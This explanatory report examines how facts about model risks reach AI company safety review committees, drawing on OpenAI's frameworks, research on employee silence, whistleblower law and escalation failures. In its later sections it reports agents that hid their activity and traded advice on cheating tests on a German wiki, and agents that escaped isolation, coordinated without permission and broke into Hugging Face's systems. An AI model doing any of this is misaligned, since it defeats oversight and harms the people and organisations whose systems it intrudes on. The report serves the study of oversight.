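# How information sharing in AI company safety review committees affects the detection of risks

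## How safety review works in AI companies and where a fact can be lost

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new models for dangerous abilities before release, and sometimes before training ends. Such abilities might include helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. After testing, someone still has to judge whether the tests were good enough, whether the planned safeguards will hold and how much remaining risk to accept. Part of that judgment usually falls to a safety review committee, a standing group inside the company that examines evidence about a model's risks and either makes decisions about training, testing or release, or advises those who do.

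A safety review committee can act only on the information that reaches it. Its members are mostly senior, but the first person to notice a danger may be an engineer reading logs or whoever is on call when a model behaves unexpectedly. OpenAI's published rules are quite detailed about how test results reach its committee, but much less detailed about how other information does.

### Who prepares, reviews and decides at OpenAI

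The main document is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. Each area has a High threshold, for models that significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical threshold, for models that create a new kind of route. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches High. For a model that reaches Critical, safeguards are also required during development.

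Several teams produce the evidence. Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) listed a preparedness team that forecasts and measures dangerous capabilities, research teams that work on safety and alignment, and platform safety teams that monitor models in public use and share what they learn with the other teams. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

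OpenAI first runs a covered model through automated tests, using the scores as a proxy for the dangerous ability. It sets in advance the score that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. Staff compile the results and "any noteworthy observations that should affect interpretation of the results" into a Capabilities Report. They submit it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a safety review committee of safety leaders from across the company. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which might mean experts trying to break the model, a laboratory study or an outside evaluation.

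If the model is over a threshold, the SAG also needs a Safeguards Report. In it, staff describe the ways the harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, the remaining risk, and any notable limits of the information. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a public summary, describes possible outcomes of the review ranging from approval to a request for more evaluation or stronger protections.

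OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. OpenAI states that the SAG has no power to "filibuster", so leadership can go ahead without it.

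The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees company leadership. It can demand reports and review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gives more detail on how the committee gets its information. Company leadership briefs it on the safety evaluations for major releases, and it has regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams. It can delay a release until the company has dealt with a concern. The committee therefore learns about a model largely from the executives whose decisions it oversees, and its contact with safety staff is the main check on their account.

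The chain can move quickly when evidence arrives in the expected form. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated August 7, 2026, describes evaluations of Astra, then an upcoming model, over the preceding few days. The evaluations and expert assessments had led the company to conclude the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. The framework provides for both test results and expert opinion.

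### Which rules are in force

Later that August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. An unreleased OpenAI model had earlier broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, although OpenAI presented the rewrite as part of a wider tightening. Much of the old document dates to 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. New monitoring was already adding about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

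OpenAI does not seem to have published version 3 of its Preparedness Framework by late November 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which declared on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, linked to the April 2025 update. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify that requirement.

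OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how the company meets laws in California and the European Union. It accompanies the older framework and does not replace it. When OpenAI (2026) published the new document, it called the older framework "the foundation" of its approach, and the new document refers readers to the older one for details of who decides on a release.

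Version 2 is therefore probably still in force, but practice has changed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, 2026, describes a safety review before each stage of a model's life. Determinations from these reviews may go to the SAG for review, and the board committee oversees them. Under the 2025 text, the SAG reviews every deployment within the framework's scope. The word "may" could mean that the SAG's role has narrowed, or it could just be loose drafting. If the role has narrowed, some determinations will never reach the one group whose job is to look at all the evidence together.

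### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's two closest rivals have similar review chains, with different people in the roles. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff wrote a capability report, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision. These two officials had roughly the role that a committee and then a leader have at OpenAI. OpenAI notes that its own pair of reports parallels Anthropic's. Anthropic also promised that staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the officer, and that complaints about the officer could go to the board.

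Google DeepMind relied more on standing councils. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council were to review and approve a response plan once a model reached an alert threshold. Both companies have since revised their documents, so these details may have changed.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the industry's policies commonly include some form of internal and external oversight. But this oversight mostly concerns whether a company follows its policy, not whether the reviewers know what the staff know.

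### What an ordinary employee can do with a fact

An engineer at OpenAI who sits on none of these bodies might notice, during an unrelated coding test, that a model got around a restriction, even though nobody asked the engineer to test for this.

The Capabilities Report is the most direct way for a fact to enter the review, since staff are supposed to include noteworthy observations in it. But OpenAI has in mind observations that change how to read the scheduled tests, and the framework does not identify who compiles the report or require them to ask other staff for observations. The engineer would have to know that someone was writing the report and who that person was.

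The framework also says employees can use the company's Raising Concerns Policy to report potential violations of the framework or problems with its implementation, and OpenAI commits to tracking reports of noncompliance and investigating them appropriately. This process suits an employee who has seen a colleague skip a required test, but it fits our engineer badly, because strange model behavior is not a policy violation and perhaps nobody has violated a policy either. Many of the facts a committee would most want, such as a doubt about a test, a surprising log, or a hunch that two results do not belong together, may likewise involve no violation.

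The incident process is a third route into safety review. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "employee escalation" as one way to detect a potential safety incident, alongside automated monitoring, user complaints and press inquiries. Staff then follow an internal response plan to decide whether the event counts as an incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. The public description does not name the SAG among those teams. The process also suits events better than suspicions, and the engineer must first decide that what happened might be an incident.

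OpenAI employees can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive material. An engineer who read the summary might notice that the committee had not considered the odd behaviour. But because the summary includes the recommendation, it is unlikely to be complete until the SAG has decided what to recommend, and OpenAI sets out no procedure for an employee who finds something missing. The framework also allows a fast track to the SAG for risks that develop rapidly, but it doesn't explain how an ordinary employee could start one.

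Security measures limit information sharing to some extent. In 2024 OpenAI announced measures that included "expanded internal information segmentation", and the 2025 framework restricts access to what a person's job requires. Such limits are reasonable when people want to steal the models, but they also mean that fewer people can see how a fact they know bears on what someone else knows.

Since November 2026, OpenAI employees have had a possible way around the internal channels, because the company agreed to let staff from four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) work with it as "embedded assessors". The assessors are meant to talk to employees, but if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, OpenAI must be brought in before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety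 program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In the same article, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued for interviews because employees tell outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

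thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms on publication, which are stricter. Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal. These terms govern what the public learns, so an assessor might still pass an employee's remark to the SAG, which would be useful. But the four published assignments concern models, tests and monitoring, and none of them is to find out what staff know that the committee does not.

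### What evidence exists

Everything so far describes rules, and the research on these companies has the same limitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four dimensions, one of which is risk governance. A study like this can show what a company has committed to, but a company could keep every commitment in a high-scoring framework and still never learn of the engineer's observation.

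No published observational study seems to have recorded what each member of an AI company's safety review committee knew before a meeting, what they said in it and what the committee did. The available evidence comes instead from companies' own post-mortems, press reports, statements by current and former employees, and research on other groups. Post-mortems are biased because companies write them after something has visibly gone wrong. They can reveal a warning that someone had and nobody used, but they rarely cover warnings that worked and cannot cover facts that were lost for good. Experiments avoid this bias because the researcher hands out the facts and knows who holds which, but their subjects are not deciding whether to release an AI model.

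### Four steps from the holder to the decision

For a fact that one employee holds to change a decision, four things have to happen.

1. The holder reports it. The engineer tells someone, in speech or writing, instead of keeping quiet or concluding that it does not matter.
2. Someone escalates it to the reviewers. Escalation means passing a fact upwards or across teams to someone with authority to act on it. A manager who files the report under routine bugs breaks the chain here.
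3. Somebody raises it in the discussion. A sentence on page 40 of a document that every member received has reached the reviewers, but if no one brings it up it plays no part in what they talk about.
4. The group gives it due weight. The members treat the fact as seriously as its reliability and its consequences warrant, which sometimes means not very seriously.

Some invented probabilities show how the losses add up. Suppose that the holder reports a fact with probability 0.8, that a reported fact reaches the reviewers with probability 0.7, that someone then raises it with probability 0.5, and that the group gives it due weight with probability 0.6. The chance that the fact gets all the way through is

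0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.168,

or about 0.17. No single step looks disastrous, and yet the company loses five facts out of six.

Now suppose a better-run meeting raises the third probability from 0.5 to 0.7. The product rises by two fifths, to about 0.24, but about three quarters of the facts still go unused. If the committee discussed everything it received and weighed all of it correctly, the last two probabilities would both be 1, and the chance would be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The other 44% of facts would never have reached the committee. With perfect reporting and escalation but the original meeting, the chance would be only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

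In practice the steps are not independent. Multiplying their probabilities still works if each one is the chance that a fact passes that step given that it passed the earlier ones. Errors arise when the steps are estimated separately, or when a change to one is assumed not to affect the others. An engineer who has seen the committee dismiss three warnings may not report a fourth, so failures at the last step can reduce the chance of passing the first. An early step can also affect a later one, because if many more reports reach the reviewers, each may get less time.

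Some facts are also more likely to get through than others. In another made-up example, half of all relevant facts are alarming, like a model caught stealing a password, and pass the four steps with probabilities 1.0, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. The other half are subtle, like a slight drift in test scores, and pass with probabilities 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. The average at each step is the same as before, but the alarming facts get through all four steps about half the time (0.504) and the subtle ones about one time in 28 (0.036), for an overall rate of 0.27. A company that judged its process by the alarming cases it remembered would greatly overestimate how well the process works for subtle ones.

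### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a real risk that the committee fails to act on, either because the relevant fact never reached the members or because they dismissed it. A false alarm is an intervention, such as a delay, a paused training run or a costly safeguard, against a risk that did not exist.

More sharing can lead to more false alarms as well as fewer missed risks. Staff also hold facts that look alarming but are not, such as a fluke result or a score from a broken test, and these reach the committee through the same steps. Suppose ten models each have a real danger that one employee has spotted, and thirty safe models each have a misleading sign that one employee has seen. Suppose also that both kinds of observation pass the first three steps at the invented rates above, and that the committee intervenes on 0.6 of the real dangers and 0.2 of the misleading signs it discusses.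 It will then make about 1.7 correct interventions and raise about 1.7 false alarms. If the chance that someone raises a fact in the meeting goes up from 0.5 to 0.7, both figures rise to about 2.4.

In this example, the first three steps only control how much information gets through, and the committee separates real dangers from misleading signs at the fourth. If the better meeting also improved members' judgment, so that they intervened on 0.7 of the real dangers and 0.1 of the misleading signs, they would make about 2.7 correct interventions and 1.2 false alarms. The kind of information staff share also matters. If they pass on only their worries, correct interventions and false alarms will both tend to increase. If the colleague who knows that the test was broken also speaks up, the committee can dismiss that false alarm and still act on the real dangers.

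How many false alarms a company should accept to avoid missing a risk depends on how much harm each error does, and OpenAI has tried to limit both. The *Frontier Governance Framework* reports that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence, deliberately risking false alarms. The *Preparedness Framework*, however, asks the SAG to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still mitigating severe risks. Interventions can be disruptive. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run.

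The two errors also differ in what a committee can learn from them. Some misses eventually become incidents that everyone can see. But when a company holds a model back, it usually never finds out whether the harm would have happened, so its staff can argue for years about whether the warning was right.

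## Why employees who know of a risk may not report it

An engineer who sees a model get around a restriction has to report it before a committee can consider it. People in that position often don't. Workplace researchers define silence as an employee withholding a relevant fact or worry from people who could act on it. By this definition, an engineer who complains about the model to a colleague is still silent if neither of them tells anyone with the authority to investigate.

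A committee cannot easily tell whether an employee kept quiet about a known risk or something else went wrong. The engineer may not have noticed the behaviour, or may not have seen why it mattered, and so needs training or better tools. The engineer may have told a manager who filed the report under routine bugs, which is a failure of escalation. Or the warning may have reached the people in charge, who carried on anyway. This is roughly what happened to two OpenAI employees who had warned executives about poor monitoring of tests, according to a congressional letter described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). A hotline would have done little for those two, because they had already reported the problem.

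### Fear, futility and bad news

The best-known study of what employees hold back, and why, is quite small. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries for 25 to 45 minutes each. They asked whether people felt comfortable taking problems to their superiors, then asked for details of occasions when they had not.

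Of the 40 employees, 34 had felt unable to raise an issue they thought important at least once, and only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up. They most often kept quiet about the poor performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%), followed by problems with how the organisation worked or performed (35%). A fifth had kept quiet about ethics or fairness. One man at a non-profit said he and his colleagues generally did not tell project directors about holes in the research process, and a safety review committee needs to hear about similar problems.

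The interviewees gave these reasons, and most gave more than one:

| Reason for keeping quiet | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Own inexperience, short tenure or low rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| An organisation closed to upward communication | 30% |
| Fear of damaging relationships | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation or punishment | 22.5% |
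| Fear of harming someone else | 20% |
| An unsupportive or unapproachable boss | 20% |

Fewer than a quarter of the employees mentioned retaliation. More worried about their reputation or about losing the goodwill of people they depended on, and a rule against firing people who speak up does not address either concern.

The researchers recruited part-time MBA students at one university, who are probably more concerned about promotion than most employees. Some earlier studies, though not all, had found that ambitious employees filter more of what they tell their bosses. The researchers also relied on interviewees' memories and counted how many had ever stayed silent. The study therefore doesn't measure the proportion of important facts that employees withhold, which is the number needed for the first step of the chain.

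Even employees with nothing to fear may dislike delivering bad news. Psychologists call this the mum effect, and Milliken and colleagues review older experiments that trace it to the discomfort people feel when delivering such news. Hierarchy appears to make the effect worse. Several studies found that subordinates softened bad news when reporting it to superiors, who may therefore not learn how serious the problem is.

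Milliken and colleagues liken the decision to a calculation of expected costs and benefits. In a simple version, an employee speaks when

p × B > q × C + e,

where p is the chance that speaking changes anything, B is how much the employee values the change, q is the chance of a bad reaction, C is how much that reaction would hurt, and e is the trouble of making the report. Take invented values of p = 0.1, B = 60, q = 0.2, C = 25 and e = 2. The benefit is 6 and the cost is 7, so the employee keeps quiet. Halving the chance of a bad reaction cuts the cost to 4.5, and the employee speaks. But if p is only 0.02, the benefit is 1.2, and the employee keeps quiet even when there is no chance of a bad reaction at all. A company could therefore make reporting perfectly safe and still hear nothing, because its staff have concluded that nobody listens.

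Milliken and colleagues point out that the formula leaves out emotion. Frightened people more easily remember things that confirm their fear, so they may overestimate q. B is also a particular problem in AI safety, because most of the benefit of preventing a disaster goes to strangers, while all the harm from speaking up falls on the employee.

A risk may go unreported even when several employees know of it, because they may all keep quiet for the same reason. Of the 34 interviewees who had kept silent, 26 said that colleagues knew of the same problem and also felt unable to raise it. Many had learned what was safe to say by watching what happened to others. If four engineers know of a problem and each independently has a 0.3 chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 0.76. But if all four once saw a manager humiliate someone for raising a doubt,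 their decisions may not be independent, and the chance that anyone reports the problem could stay close to 0.3.

Later work suggests that managers can change this to some extent. Elizabeth Morrison, one of the three interviewers, ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys with Kelly See and Caitlin Pan. Their main finding was that a sense of powerlessness contributes to silence, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up*. IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?* reports that the effect was much weaker when employees saw their supervisor as open to input.

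### Why better teams can report more errors

If employees often stay silent, the number of reports a company receives is a poor guide to the number of problems it has. Amy Edmondson encountered this problem in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), a study of medication errors in eight nursing units at two hospitals. She expected the better-led units to make fewer errors, but units whose nurses thought more highly of their manager and their working relationships tended to have higher rates of detected errors.

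Her explanation was that the better units were more willing to talk about mistakes. A research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results visited the units and interviewed staff. He found that people in the units with high rates discussed errors openly, while people in some of the others feared blame. If one unit makes 10 errors and reports 80% of them, and another makes 16 and reports 25%, the records will show 8 errors in the safer unit and 4 in the more dangerous one.

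Eight units is a very small sample, and nobody could observe the true number of errors, so some of the open units may have made more. Still, an executive at an AI company who sees one team submit three times as many safety concerns as another shouldn't conclude that the first team has the riskier model, since the second team's model could be riskier.

Edmondson developed the idea of psychological safety in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), a study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company. She defined it as a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking a question that might sound stupid. Her survey asked, for example, whether the team held mistakes against people. Teams with more psychological safety did more of what she called learning behaviour, such as seeking feedback and discussing errors, and teams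 that did more of it performed better. Members' confidence in their team's ability did not predict learning behaviour once she accounted for psychological safety.

The study measured associations at one company, so success may partly explain why teams were relaxed, rather than the reverse. It also covers only what people say within their own team. The engineer may be comfortable telling teammates about the odd behaviour but still dread describing it to a group of senior executives.

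James Detert and Edmondson took up that dread in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), a set of four studies that began with interviews of about 190 people at a large technology company. They identified unspoken rules that employees carry around about speaking to those above them:

- The boss probably feels responsible for the thing you want to criticise, and will take it personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you say anything.
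- You should not go over your boss's head.
- You should not embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

In later surveys, people who held these beliefs more strongly reported staying silent more often, even after the researchers controlled for other known influences. People can bring these beliefs from earlier jobs or from school, so a team may stay silent even under a reasonable new manager.

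The rule about solid data is probably the most damaging for safety review. The engineer has seen one strange run, cannot reproduce it and has no fix to offer, so under this rule the engineer should wait, perhaps until after the model's release. Yet a committee with access to other teams' results might have been able to make sense of the run immediately. A company has some reason to want data first, since a committee that hears every hunch will get more false alarms. But employees apply the rule privately, so nobody else gets to judge whether the hunch was worth checking.

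### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026 (the date given in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*), OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. The following week, the three published an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The people who oversee safety at OpenAI therefore heard from them only after they had left.

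Both sides agree that the dismissals happened and connect them with the handling of information, but they disagree about nearly everything else. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety research group Redwood Research. Security staff asked to see their phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with him on the app Signal. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

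OpenAI says the three employees it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company told reporters that they did so more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo that it released, OpenAI wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

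The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Balesni said the stated reason for the firing was a pretext. They say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Greenblatt denies being the source of a leak. No court or independent investigator appears to have ruled on any of this.

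Whether the dismissed employees' former colleagues stay silent depends on what they now believe. Korbak and coauthors write that the dismissals, and the way OpenAI communicated them, had made people "afraid to speak". Korbak later told the Wall Street Journal that he was hearing from colleagues who feared talking to outside groups and raising safety concerns.

If people learn what is safe by watching what happens to others, as the research suggests, then the dismissal of three well-known safety researchers could plausibly discourage other employees from speaking up, whichever side is right about the dismissals. Even if OpenAI is right on every point, an employee who does not know what the three did wrong cannot tell whether he is close to doing the same, and the easy way to stay safe is to say less to everybody. Korbak and colleagues asked for written rules on how staff may work with outside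 safety organisations, and such rules would help even if the dismissals were justified.

But the evidence that colleagues became silent is thin. It comes second-hand from people in a dispute with the company. The best-documented part of that dispute concerns conversations with outsiders, whereas a safety review committee depends on what employees say inside the company. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, noted that nobody at OpenAI had commented. Fear could explain this, but most employees anywhere would avoid commenting publicly on a colleague's dismissal.

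There is also some evidence that people spoke freely before October. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that summer to slow down AI development, and describe open disagreement as an integral part of working at OpenAI until the week they themselves lost their jobs. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy to be allowed to say so.

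That picture is hard to reconcile with 2024, when a group of current and former staff accused the company of using hardball tactics to stop people voicing concerns. The organiser, Daniel Kokotajlo, said several current employees endorsed the group's letter anonymously because they feared retaliation (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance*, 2024). OpenAI responded that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial. Perhaps the company became more open between the two letters, or perhaps some teams were always more open than others. Figures on how many concerns staff raised internally before and after October 1 would help show which, but OpenAI does not seem to have published any.

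On October 29, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask what the three dismissed employees had shared and why that was a fireable offence. Constantin reports that the Democrats also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by November 13.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI three days after that deadline. He blamed the Hugging Face attack on an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem found at every major AI lab. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegations. The suit centres on safeguards and monitoring. Such a culture might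 well discourage employees from speaking up, but the attorney general would need evidence about the employees themselves to show that it did.

### The German wiki

A few weeks before the dismissals, OpenAI faced a separate accusation of keeping staff quiet. From May 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming site, to swap advice on cheating in tests and hiding what they were doing. In late August, outside researchers found more than 15,000 edits by agents. OpenAI confirmed on September 5 that its agents had used wikis this way, but did not explain what it had known beforehand, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026).

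Reuters had broken the story the day before, citing two people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it secret. Four people also told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at this kind of activity, but that others at the company, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. It also said that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in the report on that attack. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected* carried the Reuters text, including the claims and OpenAI's replies.

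*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, gives a stronger version, in which unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. Pressuring employees to keep quiet is worse than resisting a wider investigation. OpenAI's denial, as both outlets report it, is about its lawyers and does not directly answer the claim about executives. However, that claim rests on anonymous sources, and Fortune reports it second-hand.

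Even if every allegation about the wiki episode is true, people evidently did speak up inside the company, since some officials knew and some investigators pressed for more. The failure was mostly that the matter was not escalated, or that those in charge were unwilling to pursue it. It is not publicly known whether the Safety Advisory Group ever heard of it. Any pressure on employees would discourage reporting later, when those who had felt it noticed something else odd and had to decide whether to mention it.

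### What the law asks of reporting channels

A company can try to encourage employees to report risks by giving them a formal channel, such as a hotline or an anonymous form, and promising that nobody will punish them for using it. NBC Washington's *Current and former OpenAI employees warn of AI's ‘serious risks'* reported on a 2024 letter whose signers said ordinary whistleblower protections were too narrow. They said these protections focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks come from activity that is not yet illegal.

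California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, partly addresses this complaint. It forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who report concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities, their own managers or colleagues with the authority to investigate. The employees must reasonably believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nothing illegal has happened. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and any action taken, and pass reports and responses to officers and directors at least every quarter.

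These provisions match the research fairly well. Anonymity and the ban on retaliation address fear, and the monthly update addresses the belief that speaking up is futile. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Our engineer, who found the behaviour by chance during an unrelated coding test, may not qualify. A single strange run also falls far short of a specific and substantial danger, since the act's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Directors may also get their quarterly summary after the model is released, and the act does not require the report to go to the committee reviewing that model.

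The act's list of recipients also omits private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who tells an outside safety group about a danger would have to rely on other protections. OpenAI and the three researchers are arguing about conversations of this kind.

The European Union takes a broader and softer approach. Companies can voluntarily sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI has signed it. The code's safety chapter commits signatories to promoting a healthy risk culture. It lists signs of such a culture, including leaders who set the tone, staff who can challenge decisions about risk, anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and internal reporting channels that people actively use and that lead to action. The chapter also calls for companies to remind staff of their whistleblower policy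 every year and not to retaliate against people who take information about systemic risks to the authorities.

This goes further than SB 53, because a culture in which staff can challenge decisions would help them raise hunches as well as catastrophic risks. It is also much harder to enforce. A regulator can check whether an anonymous form exists, but has to judge whether staff feel able to use it. The code also sets deadlines for telling regulators about serious incidents, but not about events like the wiki episode (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). A company can meet such a deadline only if someone inside has already reported the incident.

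### Whether channels prevent harm

The code treats active use of a channel as a good sign, which fits what Edmondson found in the hospitals. The largest study of the question, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), also suggests this. It used more than a million internal reports from hundreds of American public companies, supplied by NAVEX, a firm that runs such systems. Companies whose employees made more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less in total. In a 2018 Harvard Business Review article on the work, Stubben and Welch reported that a company one standard deviation higher in its use of the system had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

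Stubben and Welch's finding that companies with more reports face fewer lawsuits is decent evidence against the view that a rise in reports is a sign of trouble. It is much weaker evidence that the reports prevented anything. Stubben and Welch could account for measurable features of a company, such as its size, but good management is hard to measure and could easily lead to both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Suppose that well-run companies get 10 reports per thousand employees and 2 lawsuits, badly run ones get 4 reports and 6 lawsuits, and the hotline has no effect on anything. Companies with more reports would still have fewer lawsuits, but a badly run company would gain nothing by installing a better hotline.

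Lawsuits are also an odd measure of harm. An internal report might prevent a lawsuit because the company fixes the problem, or because it quietly settles with the person who complained. Hotlines at ordinary companies mostly receive complaints about problems like harassment, discrimination and theft, which happen often enough to count. The disasters that AI companies' committees worry about are so rare that a company could have a useless reporting channel for years without a resulting lawsuit.

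A better test would compare similar companies, only some of which had to introduce a reporting channel. California's law won't allow that comparison, at least among the leading developers, because it imposed the same duty on all of them on the same day.

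## Facts known to one team but not to those who decide

When an engineer reports a strange run, the manager who hears about it may not pass it on, or may leave out whatever made it worrying. Failed escalation happens when nobody conceals a fact, but it still doesn't reach a person who both has the authority to act and understands what the fact means. For example, an executive who reads a note about "unusual agent activity" could stop a test, but has no reason to if the note leaves out that the agents got onto the internet.

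### How a fact gets stuck

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon described what they called uncertainty absorption, in which people draw a conclusion from evidence, then pass it on without the evidence or their doubts. Some of this is unavoidable, since a committee cannot read every log. But whoever writes the summary in effect decides how much doubt the next reader will have.

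Suppose ten teams each examine one part of a model, and each thinks there is a 5% chance of a serious problem in its part. Each reports only "low risk", which is fair. If the problems are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The committee cannot calculate this from ten reports of "low risk", and will probably conclude that the whole model is low risk too.

A fact can also stay within one team because it fits no single reporting category. Companies tend to send intrusions to the security team, harmful outputs to a safety team and cheating in training to researchers. An AI agent that breaks into a server to cheat on a test belongs in all three categories. Security staff may repair the server and close the case, while the researchers who would have worried about the cheating never hear of it.

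A committee may not hear about work that falls outside its scope. If it reviews models before release, for example, staff may have no occasion to tell it about a research model that nobody plans to release, even if they follow every rule.

### Who knew what before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got around the controls isolating them, coordinated with one another without permission and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI described the internal history in a technical report on August 26 and published a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the same day. Together they show in unusual detail how a warning was, or was not, passed on within an AI company.

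| Date in 2026 | Who | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent was using an improvised message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | OpenAI does not say whom the team told |
| June 27 | On-call responders | A security alert came from a hacking test in which agents were using the message board and moving through the network | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
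| July 5 and 6 | Incident responders and their leaders | Agents had gained administrator control of an internal software service | Took the service offline, closed the known weaknesses and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | OpenAI does not say who decided | The service had new protections | Resumed the hacking tests |
| July 19 and 20 | Security staff | An alert showed unusual account activity, which they then connected to Hugging Face | Began stopping the tests and informed Hugging Face |

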